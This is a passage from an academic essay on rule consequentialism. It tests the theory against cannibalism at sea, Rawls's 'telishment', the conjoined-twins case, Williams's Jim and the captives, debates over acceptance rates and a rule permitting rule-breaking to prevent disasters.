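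Coleridge also thought that the men might have had a duty to die. He cited the duties of a captain to his crew, of a crew to its passengers, and of soldiers to women and children in a shipwreck, as well as Christ's example. A rule consequentialist can accept many such duties for their good effects, but not simply because self-sacrifice is noble or Christian. Passengers, for example, are safer and more willing to travel if crews accept a duty to protect them.

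Coleridge's appeal to the equal worth of lives is harder for a rule consequentialist to use. He asked whether the comparative value of lives was to be measured by strength, intellect or something else. She can agree that Parker's life counted for as much as Dudley's. But if each life counts equally, three count for more than one, which favours the killing. Equality forbids the killing only if it means that nobody may weigh several people's lives together against one person's. She cannot adopt that principle, because she adds up lives whenever she compares codes.

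### Rawls's judge and legislator

Coleridge said that judges must declare the law even when it seems too severe on individuals. Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) explains why someone who justifies laws by their consequences might agree. Suppose a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father will say it is to protect good people from bad ones. A judge looks back at what J did, as in the father's first answer, while a legislator looks ahead to what the law will achieve, as in the second.

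Rawls used the distinction to answer an objection by E. F. Carritt. Suppose a very cruel crime becomes common and the police cannot catch any of the criminals. Carritt thought that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if everyone believed him guilty. Foot's judge, who could stop a riot by framing someone, has a similar opportunity. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do this. A utilitarian must assess the institution that would give someone this authority, not just a single hanging.

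He therefore imagined an institution called "telishment". Its officials are senior judges, who consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature. They may have an innocent man tried and condemned if they think it would be best for society, but only during a wave of crimes like the one they charge him with.

Rawls thought the hazards were enormous. It is hard to see who could check the officials, how anyone could tell whether they had exceeded their powers, or how to limit the risks of such systematic deception. The public's attitude to the courts would also change, because people would not know whether a convicted man had committed a crime or the officials had telished him. They would wonder whether to feel sorry for him and whether the same might happen to them. Rawls compared punishment to a system of prices that discourages crime. Punishing innocent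 people would be like changing prices at random and telling customers what they owe only after they have agreed to buy.

Rule consequentialists use the same kind of argument against the permissive code for surgeons, and it has the same weakness here. If officials telished one person every ten years in a country of 50 million, someone who lived to eighty would run a risk of about 1 in 6 million. Few people would worry about that. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rawls, “Two Concepts of Rules”*, a handout for an ethics course, reasonably asks whether considerations of utility would "definitely" lead us to reject telishment.

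Besides causing fear, the institution would let officials use their power against political opponents, who could not prove the abuse because an authorised trial and an abusive one would look the same. Its benefits would also depend on the public not understanding it, because hanging an innocent man deters criminals only if they think he was guilty. Once people knew that officials framed someone during crime waves, they would trust convictions least at those times.

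### A killing that no institution defines

Rawls went further and argued that, within some institutions, it makes no sense to ask whether breaking a rule would be best. On what he called the summary conception, rules sum up past decisions about what was best, and anyone may set them aside in an unusual case. On the practice conception, rules define an activity. For example, nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole misunderstands the game.

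Rawls thought promising was a practice of this kind. The point of promising is to give up one's freedom to do whatever later seems best, so someone who breaks a promise merely because that would be best on the whole does not understand what promising is. This would apply to the friend of the dying man on the desert island, since Rawls discusses a similar promise known only to a father and son. He allowed that the practice may include a defence for breaking a promise when keeping it would have extremely severe consequences.

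The killing of Parker is different because Dudley could kill him with a knife whether or not any institution existed, and the question of whether to do it made sense without one. Rawls acknowledged this limit in a footnote on the last page of his paper, where he says that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life and that his conception is more relevant to law.

It does help explain what the judges did. Convicting or sentencing someone is an act within an institution, so Coleridge could not acquit two men simply because acquitting them would do more good. But he found no decided case that settled the matter. When he asked what would follow from admitting the excuse, he was thinking as a legislator. The MIT handout raises a doubt even about acts within institutions. I cannot give a child a fourth strike, but I can throw him the ball again, and it makes sense to ask whether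 I should. Similarly, one can ask whether to lock J up even if the law settles whether doing so counts as punishment.

A rule consequentialist therefore can't answer the charge of rule worship by saying that Dudley misunderstood a practice. She holds that the best code makes his act wrong, but she still has to explain why he should follow it when breaking it will probably save three people.

### Drawing lots on the longboat

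American judges had already considered a different rule. In April 1841 the *William Brown* hit ice off Newfoundland and sank. The legal scholar Edward Lyons describes in *Slaughter of the Innocents* (2013) how nine sailors and thirty-three passengers crowded into a leaking longboat. The following night the sea grew rough, and the mate ordered the crew to lighten the boat without separating married couples or throwing any women overboard. Sixteen passengers died, two of them women, but all nine sailors survived.

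One passenger, Francis Askin, offered a sailor called Alexander Holmes five sovereigns to spare him until morning, when they could draw lots. Holmes threw him overboard. Askin struggled violently and the boat did not sink, so it may have been steadier than the crew feared. After daybreak, when the danger had passed, the sailors found two men who had hidden in the dark. They made the men help with the bailing and then threw them overboard too. A ship rescued the others soon afterwards. The case is a strong example of why people in danger should not judge for themselves whether killing is necessary.

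In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), Justice Henry Baldwin told the jurors that a crew must protect its passengers, and that no sailor may save himself by sacrificing a passenger unless he is needed to work the boat. He said that people who owe each other no special duty should draw lots if there is time. The Philadelphia jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter, and he received six months in prison and a $20 fine.

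Before Baldwin addressed the jury, Holmes's lawyers argued that nobody could draw lots at midnight in a sinking boat, and that a draw would have separated husbands from wives. But the mate had spoken of casting lots that morning, so the crew had a day to prepare.

Drawing lots prevents the strong from choosing the weak. It also makes people judge the danger more honestly. In the earlier calculation, a man who was sure to be spared gained from a killing whenever *q* was above zero. If he must enter a fair draw among four people, his chance of survival is ¾(*p* + *q*), which exceeds *p* only if *q* is greater than *p*/3, the same condition under which the killing saves more lives on average. With *p* at 30 per cent and *q* at 6 per cent, the draw would reduce his chance to 27 per cent, so he would rather wait.

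A rule that permits killing only after a fair draw therefore answers much of what Coleridge said about judging and choosing. Unlike the survival lottery, it would affect only people already in danger together. But somebody might cheat, and the loser might fight, in which case Baldwin thought the others could use force. If the rule covered only volunteers, a man like Brooks could refuse the draw and still eat the loser.

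### Counting lives in a statute

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for legislatures to copy, has a more permissive rule. *Justification*, an encyclopedia article on the necessity defence, quotes the rule, which lets people do what they believe necessary to avoid an evil if that evil is greater than the one the law they break is meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the law already deals with the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence. Edward Lyons quotes the official commentary, which considers it "ethically preferable" to kill one innocent person if many people would otherwise die.

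Hawaii enacted a version that requires the danger to be imminent. The commentary on the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* says that the section would justify throwing passengers out of an overloaded boat if all its conditions were met. It argues partly that people will probably kill a few to save many even if it is illegal, so punishment would not deter them, and partly that every life has equal value, so a killing can be justified if it saves more lives than it takes. Coleridge had used the equal worth of lives to argue the opposite.

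This rule partly answers his question about who is to judge, because a court and a jury decide afterwards whether the killer really chose the lesser evil. But in a case like Parker's they would hear only from the survivors. The rule also seems too broad, because its wording doesn't clearly exclude a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to save three who would otherwise die today. A court might conclude that the legislature never meant to protect her, but patients would want more assurance than that.

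According to Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity*, the federal government and most American states have refused to enact any form of the necessity defence, and the states that have enacted one restrict it significantly. Rule consequentialists therefore have little experience of what happens when a society accepts the rule, though the legislatures' refusal doesn't prove that it would do harm.

### The twins who could not both live

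England's Court of Appeal permitted a killing in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2000). The twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary, were joined at the pelvis. Mary's heart and lungs did not work properly, and she lived only because Jodie's heart pumped oxygenated blood through both bodies. The strain on Jodie's heart would probably kill them both within months. Surgeons could separate them and give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. The parents refused consent because they could not agree to kill one daughter, even to save the other.

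The court allowed the operation. Lord Justice Ward compared it with self-defence because Mary was draining Jodie's lifeblood, though he did not think Mary was to blame. He limited the decision to cases where it is impossible to save X without causing Y's death, and where Y's continued existence is bound to kill X within a short time. X must also be capable of living independently, and Y must be incapable of it whatever doctors do.

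Lord Justice Brooke thought that the reasoning in Dudley and Stephens didn't rule the operation out, partly because nobody had to choose a victim. He called Mary "self-designated for a very early death". He compared her with a young man who froze on a rope ladder during the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987 and blocked the escape of dozens of people in the water. An army corporal eventually told others to push him off, and nobody saw him again.

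A rule consequentialist can readily accept a permission with Ward's limits. Such operations are very rare, and doctors will nearly always have time to ask a court first, so the people who decide whether the operation is necessary have nothing to gain from it. Healthy patients have no reason to be afraid. But someone who rejects consequentialism can also accept the decision, on the ground that Mary was a threat to Jodie, while Parker was no threat to anybody.

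Ward's requirement that Y endanger X is important here because Dudley could have said that Parker would die soon anyway. If that were enough, starving sailors could justify a killing just by persuading themselves that one of them was dying faster than the rest.

### Conviction followed by mercy

Coleridge knew he was asking a great deal of starving men. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves," he wrote. He would not let compassion change the definition of murder, and left mercy to the Crown. Baldwin likewise told his jury that the law could punish a killing "in mercy" without treating it as innocent.

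This can fit rule consequentialism quite well. The best code contains rules about blame and punishment as well as killing, so it can forbid an act and still be lenient towards people who did it under terrible pressure. A harsher sentence would have done little good, since the threat of hanging will hardly deter men who expect to die of thirst within days. Dudley's case also differs from the blameless wrongdoing that act consequentialists describe, where a person does wrong *because* she follows a good rule. Dudley broke a good rule, and the pressure he was under reduced his blame without removing it.

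Mercy becomes a problem if everyone can predict it, because people would then know that the penalty for killing a cabin boy is six months in prison, and most starving men would gladly accept that. A rule consequentialist who thinks moral rules must be public cannot rely on people knowing about the conviction but not the commutation. She can say that by convicting Parker's killers, the court also tells people that they wronged him. People who have taken that to heart may refuse to kill even when the penalty is light.

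But mercy is a poor substitute for permission when we want people to do the act. In *Re A*, Brooke contrasted two cases. In the first, about murder under duress, Lord Hailsham thought that prosecutors' discretion, parole and the royal prerogative could prevent the worst hardships. In the second, a later case, a man said he had taken a loaded sub-machine gun from someone who was going to use it. The Court of Appeal thought it unsatisfactory to rely on prosecutors not to charge such people or on courts to discharge them, since even a discharge leaves a conviction. The twins' surgeons were in a similar position. If the court had told them that separating the twins was murder but that the Crown would probably be merciful, they might well have refused to operate, and Jodie would have died.

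A rule consequentialist therefore has to decide whether the best code always forbids starving sailors to kill or permits them to kill after a fair draw. If it permits a draw, four sailors who all agreed to one and abided by the result did nothing wrong, and mercy would be the wrong response. A court might still have reason to convict the survivors, because they would be the only witnesses and it could not tell an honest draw from a story they had agreed on. Dudley and Stephens could not use this defence, since they killed Parker without holding a draw or asking him.

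## Killing one captive to stop the killing of the rest

Hunger and thirst threatened the sailors who killed Richard Parker, but in a case that Bernard Williams invented, the threat comes from another person. Jim wanders into the square of a small South American town, where soldiers have tied twenty Indians up against a wall. The captain explains that he is about to have these randomly chosen inhabitants shot to discourage protests against the government. Because Jim is an honoured foreign guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

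Williams told this story in *Utilitarianism for and against*, the book he wrote with Smart, to criticise utilitarianism. But he thought the utilitarian was "probably right" that Jim should shoot. He objected that a utilitarian finds this answer obvious, because on the utilitarian view one death is better than twenty and it makes no difference who does the killing.

On this view, Jim is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams called this negative responsibility. He accepted that if Jim refused, the captives' families could truthfully tell him he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and a captain who said Jim had left him no alternative would be lying. Williams thought we are each specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that utilitarians cannot make sense of this. People build their lives around certain commitments,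 such as a hatred of killing. A utilitarian has to treat these as one source of satisfaction among others, and give them up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome overall. Williams called this demand an attack on a person's integrity.

In a companion case, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he declines, a more zealous man will take it. Williams thought utilitarians would be wrong to say that George should accept. He left open why the distinction between one's own acts and other people's seems to matter less for Jim than for George.

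One could accuse Jim of self-indulgent squeamishness if he refused. Williams found this charge powerful but thought it could not settle whether Jim should shoot. To accept it, Jim would have to treat his horror as just an unpleasant feeling, which would weigh almost nothing against nineteen lives. If Jim instead takes his horror as a sign that shooting the man would be wrong, he still has to decide whether that is true.

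A rule consequentialist can agree with Williams's verdict without mentioning integrity. Like Parker, the captive Jim shoots would probably have died anyway. If Jim chooses at random, each captive's chance of survival rises from zero to 95 per cent. A rule that allowed such killings would endanger nobody who was otherwise safe, so it would cause little fear. It might still invite abuse. Commanders could use such offers to turn witnesses into accomplices, and soldiers who had joined in a massacre could claim to have killed one person to save the rest.

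### Why not kill one person to prevent three killings?

Suppose instead that the captain holds three captives and will free them only if Jim shoots a villager watching from her doorway. She is in no danger unless Jim accepts. The case is now very like the surgeon's, except that the three would be killed rather than die of disease.

This difference makes refusal harder to defend. Suppose that a death counts as a loss of 1, and that a killing is worse than a death from disease by some further amount *k*. For the surgeon, the losses are

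killing: 1 + *k*

refusing: 3

so an act consequentialist can tell her to refuse if *k* is greater than 2. For Jim, they are

killing: 1 + *k*

refusing: 3(1 + *k*)

so he should shoot the villager whatever *k* is. The worse we think killing is, the stronger his reason to prevent three killings by committing one. This is the puzzle about constraints. If Jim may not shoot her, the explanation cannot simply be that killing is a very bad thing to have happen. Williams raised the same issue when he asked how far our objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed.

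A rule consequentialist counts killings when she chooses a code, not again when Jim applies it. If people generally accepted a rule that let them kill bystanders to prevent more killings, anyone with captives and a gun could get decent people to kill whomever he liked. If people are known to refuse, he gains much less by threatening. Someone who wanted as few killings as possible might therefore prefer everybody to accept the rule "do not kill" rather than "minimize killings".

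This argument works best against people who make threats to get something. A captain who merely wants to entertain a guest, and would have shot his captives anyway, gains little from Jim's cooperation. A rule consequentialist then has to rely on the same considerations as in the surgeon's case. Villagers would fear visitors who were prepared to shoot them, and visitors might believe false threats or use threats as excuses for killing.

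Woodard (2022) argues in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* that rule consequentialism has an advantage over act consequentialism because it can support a constraint against killing. If the ideal code contains a rule against killing, Jim, who can save the other captives by killing one, has a reason not to kill that does not depend on the outcome. He is under a constraint as long as his reason to save people does not always outweigh that reason.

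Woodard's own example is a series of cases in which someone could break a promise to prevent harm, with the harm growing from trivial to disastrous. In every case she has a reason to keep the promise and a reason to prevent the harm, and only their relative importance changes. If she has internalised the ideal code, she is averse both to breaking promises and to letting people come to harm, so she feels torn. Jim would likewise feel torn between sparing the villager and saving the captives, and rightly, since he has a reason to do each.

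Woodard admits that act consequentialists have a more attractive general account of reasons than rule consequentialists do. Act consequentialists hold that every reason is a reason to make the world better, while rule consequentialists hold that all reasons come from rules in the ideal code. So someone who does not believe in constraints might well prefer act consequentialism.

### Ranking outcomes from where Jim stands

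Act consequentialists can try to include constraints by letting the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting, an approach Douglas Portmore has defended. Three killings by Pedro may be worse than one by Jim from an impartial point of view, but better *relative to Jim*. If each person should bring about whatever is best relative to himself, Jim should refuse to kill the captive.

Let one killing by Jim count, relative to him, as much as *w* killings by other people. He should spare the watching villager if *w* is greater than 3. In Williams's original story, where twenty captives will die if Jim refuses, he should refuse only if *w* is greater than 20. Someone who thinks Jim may shoot one of the twenty captives but not the villager can set *w* between 3 and 20.

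The ranking also has to depend on time. Suppose Jim has planted a bomb that will kill three people tomorrow, and he can stop it only by killing someone today. If the constraint forbids this, then from his standpoint today, a killing he commits today must count for more than a killing by his bomb tomorrow. Woodard finds such claims about value highly implausible. He adds that they would spoil the simple idea that made act consequentialism attractive, since Jim would no longer be trying to make the world better from everybody's point of view.

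The claim about persons seems easier to accept than Woodard allows. A father can reasonably think it worse, from his own standpoint, to have killed a child than to have read about a killing in the newspaper. But *w* only reflects how strongly we think Jim should refuse, and doesn't explain why his own killings should count for more. Suikkanen's hybrid view also gives each agent her own ranking, but takes part of it from the ideal code. Rule consequentialists explain the constraint by the consequences of people accepting it, though critics say this is the wrong kind of reason.

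### A code for a world without captains

The captives in Jim's story are in danger because the captain has not accepted the ideal code. If everybody accepted it, nobody would shoot people for protesting, and no visitor would receive such an offer. The ideal-world objection is that a code chosen for that world might be useless or even harmful in Jim's situation.

Parfit illustrated it with pacifism, an example Podgorski retells in *Wouldn’t it be Nice?* (2018). If everyone followed the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful. But in the actual world some people are violent, and those who followed the rule could not defend themselves or anyone else.

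Universal compliance with a pacifist rule has the same consequences whether or not the rule allows violence in defence against people who are already violent. If everybody complies, nobody is violent first, so nobody ever uses the exception. The same is true of a rule that forbids violence unless someone else starts it, and then requires people to kill as many others as they can. If rules are judged only by the consequences of universal compliance, all three rank equally, even though the defensive exception seems an easy improvement. Judging them by the consequences of universal acceptance doesn't help either, because the plain pacifist rule is simpler to learn and may rank higher.

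Hooker breaks ties in favour of the code closest to conventional morality, which would probably exclude the murderous rule. But Podgorski points out that this makes the answer depend on what people already believe. If conventional morality required people to answer violence with massacre, the tie-break would favour a code that required it too.

Hooker gave a gentler example in *Ideal Code, Real World*. Ten people fall from the deck of a ship, and ten others, including me, could each easily throw them a lifejacket. I throw one and then notice that nobody else is helping. If everyone accepted a rule to throw one lifejacket, all ten would be saved, so it looks as if I have done my share and may leave nine people to drown.

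The objection also applies to theories other than rule consequentialism. Rumbold (2024), in *The ideal worlds objection*, says it is meant to reveal a potentially fatal flaw in several influential theories, including Scanlon's contractualism and Kant's test of whether we could will a maxim as a law of nature.

### What share of people should accept the code?

Most replies to the objection lower the acceptance rate. At Hooker's 90 per cent, one of the ten people on deck does not accept the code. If the rest throw only one lifejacket each, someone drowns. A rule that also requires people to throw another if somebody is still in the water has better results and adds almost no burden. Hooker and Fletcher hold that when others refuse to help, the duties to help people and to prevent disasters can require more than one's fair share. On their view, these duties end only when a person has sacrificed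 a significant amount over her whole life, and throwing ten lifejackets is a far smaller sacrifice.

Even if 90 per cent of people accept the code, some will still act like the captain and Pedro, so the code needs rules for dealing with them. Hooker chose 90 per cent as a compromise, close enough to 100 per cent to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everybody but low enough for the problems caused by wrongdoers to show up. Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that the choice is arbitrary and that a code suited to 90 per cent acceptance may be a poor guide where only 60 per cent accept it. Hooker and Fletcher answer that the arbitrariness matters little if the resulting rules are plausible. They add that some rules, such as the one against killing innocent people, seem binding no matter how many others accept them.

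Ridge proposes averaging a code's expected value over every rate of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent. Hooker and Fletcher reply that a single unusual rate could then decide the result. They suppose that code A is worth 100 at each of three rates, while code B is worth 323 when everybody accepts it and −10 at the other two rates. B has the higher average, 101 against 100, although it is worse at two of the three rates.

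Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (2010), suggests comparing codes at the acceptance rate at which each does the most good. People teaching a code can influence how many will accept it, for example by teaching more harshly, but beyond some point the harm from the teaching outweighs the benefit. In Smith's example, code E is better than code F if everyone accepts them, but F is better when each is at its best rate, about 80 per cent for E and 75 per cent for F. Smith thinks sensible teachers would choose F and aim for 75 per cent.

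Versions of rule consequentialism that evaluate the teaching of a moral code do not have to choose an acceptance rate, because they use a prediction of how many pupils will accept the code. Timothy Miller (2016) developed a version that calculates acceptance rates this way and allows them to vary.

### When the rate decides whether Jim may shoot

An invented example shows how much can depend on the rate. Suppose two codes differ only in their rules about captives. The strict rule forbids killing a captive, whatever others threaten to do. The lenient rule allows killing one captive if the rest will then go free.

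If nobody accepted the code, officers would make 100 offers a year like the captain's, each involving four captives. The number of offers falls in proportion as more people accept the code. Under the strict rule, all four captives die each time. Under the lenient rule, a visitor who accepts the rule shoots one captive and saves the other three, while a visitor who does not accept it walks away and all four die. People also misuse the lenient rule by imagining or inventing threats. The number of people who die in these killings, which save nobody, rises in proportion to acceptance and would reach 60 a year if everyone accepted the rule.

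If *r* is the share of people who accept the code, the number of deaths a year is

strict: 400(1 − *r*)

lenient: 400(1 − *r*) − 300*r*(1 − *r*) + 60*r*.

| Acceptance rate | Deaths under the strict rule | Deaths under the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 60 |
| 90% | 40 | 67 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 70% | 120 | 99 |
| 50% | 200 | 155 |

The lenient rule is better when acceptance is below 80 per cent. Above that, real threats are so rare that deaths from misuse of the rule outnumber the lives it saves, so Hooker would choose the strict rule, and Jim may not shoot. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the strict rule results in 200 deaths and the lenient rule in about 180, so on Ridge's view Jim may shoot.

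Smith's method selects the strict rule if teaching has no drawbacks, because each code then does best at 100 per cent acceptance. But if raising acceptance above 70 per cent required teaching so harsh that it did more harm than good, both codes would do best at 70 per cent, and the method would select the lenient rule. If the same share of pupils would accept either code, a teaching theorist has to predict whether that share would be above or below 80 per cent.

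Hooker and Fletcher might say that the rate should not matter here, because the rule against killing innocent people holds whatever others accept. That is plausible for the surgeon but less so for Jim, since even Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

Smith concludes that the fixed rate, the average and the best rate all fail. One reason is that we cannot tell what a code would achieve at 70 per cent acceptance without knowing what the other 30 per cent would do. The example above stipulates this. People who reject a code might follow a slightly different one, or conventional morality, or their own interests. Smith compares two codes in a case with two people, only one of whom accepts the code being assessed. The second code is better, by 175 to 160, if the other person acts from self-interest, but the first is better, by 80 to 70, if he follows conventional morality. Smith sees no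 principled way to choose between these assumptions.

The other reason concerns rules that depend on what others are doing. Three factories stand on a river that stays healthy if no more than one of them dumps its waste there. Under a sensible rule, each owner dumps if both others are dumping, burns the waste if exactly one is, and dumps if neither is. All three owners follow this rule when they all dump, which ruins the river, but also when one dumps and two burn, which keeps it healthy. So the consequences of everybody accepting the rule are indeterminate. A code that required Jim to shoot or refuse depending on what other visitors were doing might have the same defect.

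A teaching theorist can try to predict what pupils who reject the code would do, since they have had the same lessons as everyone else. But that prediction is about a world where the captain learned the ideal code as a child, unlike the captain Jim faces.

### A machine that will never run

Podgorski thinks the original theory failed because it tested rules in a world that the agent cannot bring about. On this view, all the repairs based on acceptance rates address the wrong fault, since they rest on the assumption that the test world was too good. A world with 90 per cent acceptance is more realistic, but Jim cannot bring that about either.

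Suppose someone has built a machine that will cure every disease if exactly 90 per cent of people accept the rule "always shoot anyone a captain tells you to shoot". Everybody knows how the machine works, but hardly anyone accepts the rule, so the machine will never run. At 90 per cent acceptance, the rule would do more good than any alternative. Hooker's ideal code would therefore contain it, and Jim would have to shoot the villager in her doorway even if nobody benefited.

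In Podgorski's own example, the rule is to do a jumping jack at noon every day. One device will produce endless good things if a certain share of people accept the rule, and another will destroy the universe if anybody does a jumping jack when the share is different. The actual share is different, so jumping will destroy the universe, but Hooker's theory still requires people to jump. Adding a rule to prevent disasters would not help, because we can stipulate that the good device works only if people accept the jumping rule without exceptions.

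We can adjust the devices to defeat the other proposals. If the good device works at every rate above 80 per cent, it raises the jumping rule's average enough for Ridge to recommend that rule. If it works at 100 per cent, no other rule can do better at its own best rate than the jumping rule does at 100 per cent. Parfit had suggested following the rules that do best at *every* rate, but no rules would qualify if different devices rewarded incompatible rules at different rates, as they could.

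If a rule consequentialist treated the consequences of the agent's own compliance in the actual world as decisive, the collapse objection would succeed. We could improve any code that told Jim or anyone else not to do the best act by adding an exception for exactly those circumstances.

Podgorski considers two further replies. One is to test rules only in normal worlds, where there are no such machines. Podgorski finds this ad hoc, since we count the effects of other machines, and thinks the invented devices only exaggerate real effects, such as the good that pacifism would do if everyone accepted it. The other reply is that the best code gives us only one kind of reason among several, so the other reasons could stop us from destroying the universe. But when the reasons are closely balanced, a machine that never runs could still determine what we ought to do.

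The objection also applies to the rule consequentialist's main argument against the surgeon, which was that patients would be terrified if people generally accepted a code that allowed her to kill. People do not accept such a code, so neither the terror nor the machine's output is real. If Jim should ignore the machine, why should the surgeon care about the terror? A rule consequentialist can say that the terror would follow from human nature, whereas the machine is an accident. But her theory, as Hooker states it, counts every consequence of accepting a code, accidental or not.

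Those who share Podgorski's doubts can still believe in constraints. Woodard argued in an earlier book that we can have reasons to take part in a good pattern of behaviour even if nobody else will. One of his examples is the apparent wrongness of shooting one person to stop someone else from killing twenty. Podgorski replies that an ordinary constraint on what each person may do explains this naturally, without appealing to a pattern that will never exist.

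### Judging rules by what people actually do

Caleb Perl proposed in 2021 that we judge rules by actual behaviour only. On Perl's view, we should follow the sufficiently general rules with the greatest moral value, and a rule's value is all the actual good, minus the bad, that results from acts the rule counts as right. To compare a rule requiring fair trials with one that lets officials frame innocent people when discovery is unlikely, we compare the total past and future effects of actual fair trials with those of actual frame-ups. In Jim's case, we would look at the results of people's actual refusals to kill under threat and of their decisions to go along. A machine that never runs cannot change the result, because it has no actual effects.

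In *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, Perl explains that theories based on merely possible behaviour can imply that one person acts rightly and another wrongly only because an idle machine exists in one of their worlds. The two people could be exactly alike in their thoughts, their circumstances and the effects of their acts. Perl accepts this as a genuine objection to theories such as Hooker's. A view based on actual behaviour can still account for goods that no single person can produce. Public trust in the courts, for example, depends on how sheriffs in general behave, even though one sheriff who secretly frames a man to satisfy a lynch mob will not destroy it.

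Benedict Rumbold has argued that Perl's view doesn't escape the ideal-world objection. In one of his cases, two contestants on a game show can win money for a charity that saves lives. They save the most people if both press a green button, and every earlier pair has done so. Today I am a contestant, and my partner truthfully says that she will not press green. We will save some people if I press red, but nobody if I press green. Yet Perl's view counts all the lives saved in earlier shows in favor of the rule "press green", so it seems to require me to press green. Those earlier successes are real, but I cannot affect them any more than I can affect what happens in another possible world.

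Perl could answer that a more general rule, such as choosing a greater benefit over a lesser one, would require me to press red. Rumbold replies that traditional rule consequentialists can use general rules too, so this gives Perl no advantage, and that the problem arises in other cases too. Suppose I am one of two judges who must sentence a group of criminals. If we both consider the evidence properly, the sentences will be just. If we both decide at random, they will be moderately unjust. If we disagree, an appeal court will impose terribly unjust ones. My colleague has announced that she will not consider the evidence. On Perl's view, the right rule presumably requires judges to consider it properly, but if I alone follow that rule, the criminals will get the terribly unjust sentences.

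Perl might prefer a conditional rule, such as pressing green unless other people are pressing red. Rumbold then imagines that, years later, someone follows this rule and so sets off a real device that does immense harm. That harm would count against the rule today, and I would have to press green again and save nobody.

Another of Rumbold's objections concerns wrongdoing that nobody discovers. Most of the harm from an extramarital affair comes from its discovery, so a rule permitting affairs that stay secret would be credited with their pleasure and very little pain. The objection seems to apply to the surgeon as well. A rule permitting killings that save three people and stay secret would be credited with the lives saved, and nobody's fear would count against it. A traditional rule consequentialist can reply that patients would be afraid if everybody knew that surgeons accepted this rule.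 Perl cannot count that fear, because it never occurs. Perl could call the rule insufficiently general, but would then have to say how general a rule must be.

Perl answers a different objection, in which a gremlin really does interfere. Suppose it causes a new disaster for every person who rejects the morality of Roman slave owners. On Perl's view, beating slaves could then be permissible, which almost everybody would find absurd. Perl replies that this reaction is not good evidence against the view.

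The reply starts from how little most of us know about the effects of rules. Perl considers rules about sacrificing one person's toe to save another's life. A development economist could study how people behave when they expect others to accept one such rule or another, but the rest of us have only opinions to add. If rule consequentialism is true and our moral judgments are justified, the justification cannot come from our own ability to see how right and wrong depend on such facts. It may come from what our communities have learned over many generations about which rules work. That experience includes many false excuses for slavery but no gremlins, so we would still feel certain that slavery was wrong even where the facts had changed. Perl compares this certainty to the way a pencil in a glass of water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

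This defence creates a problem for anyone who, like Hooker, tests theories against our convictions. If judgments about gremlins count for nothing because our experience does not cover them, judgments about a surgeon who is certain never to be found out may not count for much either. Rule consequentialists also have to explain how our ordinary moral convictions can support their theory when we know so little about the effects of rules. Perl thinks the appeal to our communities' experience fails to explain this, and sketched a different explanation in earlier work, but allows that the problem may be unsolvable. Jim's case is closer to our experience than the gremlin's, since armies have often shot hostages to frighten a population. Judgments about whether Jim may shoot should therefore be among the more trustworthy ones, but many people are unsure what to think about his case.

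## When far more than three lives are at stake

One reason Foot imagined for killing a man was to make a serum from his body. Suppose an epidemic is spreading through the surgeon's country, and the only cure is a serum she could make by draining all the healthy young man's blood. If the serum would save three people, this is the same as the original case. If it would save a thousand, some people who were sure she should refuse may hesitate. If it would save a million, many will think she should kill him.

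Neither an act consequentialist nor someone who thinks the ban on killing is absolute has anything to reconsider as the number rises. The act consequentialist already thought the agent should kill one person to save three. A rule consequentialist seems to be in the worst position, because the rule-worship objection was already troubling when following the rule meant a net loss of two lives, and now the net loss is nearly a million.

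### A rule about disasters

Brandt and Hooker reply that the best code includes a further rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do so. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Hooker offers this rule as the answer to critics who think rule consequentialists would keep to their rules while a catastrophe unfolded.

Woodard points out that Hooker argues for the disaster rule in the same way as for every other rule, by claiming that a code does more good with it than without it. The rule is therefore not just an ad hoc answer to an embarrassing case. If two codes differ only in whether they include it, people who accept them behave alike nearly all the time, so the rule adds little to anyone's fears. But occasionally somebody can save a whole town by telling a lie or stealing a boat, and then the code with the rule does far better. The rule's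 only drawback is the effort of teaching it.

If a code that allowed people to kill to save a million lives also had to allow it to save two, the collapse objection would succeed. Hooker replies that act consequentialism requires people to lie, steal or harm the innocent for even slightly more expected good, whereas the disaster rule applies only when the difference is very much larger. Suppose the code lets the surgeon kill one person only to save a thousand or more. Rule consequentialism then agrees with act consequentialism in those cases, and disagrees about every number from 2 to 999. To prove that the two theories collapse into one, a critic would have to show that each lowering of the threshold, all the way down to two, would make the code better for people to accept.

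The disaster rule may also permit acts it does not require. In one of Woollard's examples, John can save a stranger from a year of torture only by telling a lie and undergoing three months of torture himself. He may well be permitted to do this without being required to. Hooker likewise limits how much the rule can demand of people over a lifetime. The starvation of strangers is a disaster, and without a limit everyone would have to give to charity until they were poor themselves. A code could therefore permit the surgeon to kill one person to save a million without making her blameworthy if she could not bring herself to do it.

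### Are three deaths a disaster?

A newspaper might well call three deaths in a house fire a disaster. If "disaster" had that meaning in the ideal code, the disaster rule would allow the surgeon to kill the young man for his organs, which rule consequentialists wanted to show was wrong.

Hooker avoids this by letting what counts as a disaster depend on the rule to be broken. A small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but it takes a larger one to justify stealing. In a passage that Woodard quotes, it takes "a much larger disaster" to justify seriously injuring innocent people. One death can be enough to justify a soldier in leaving his post.

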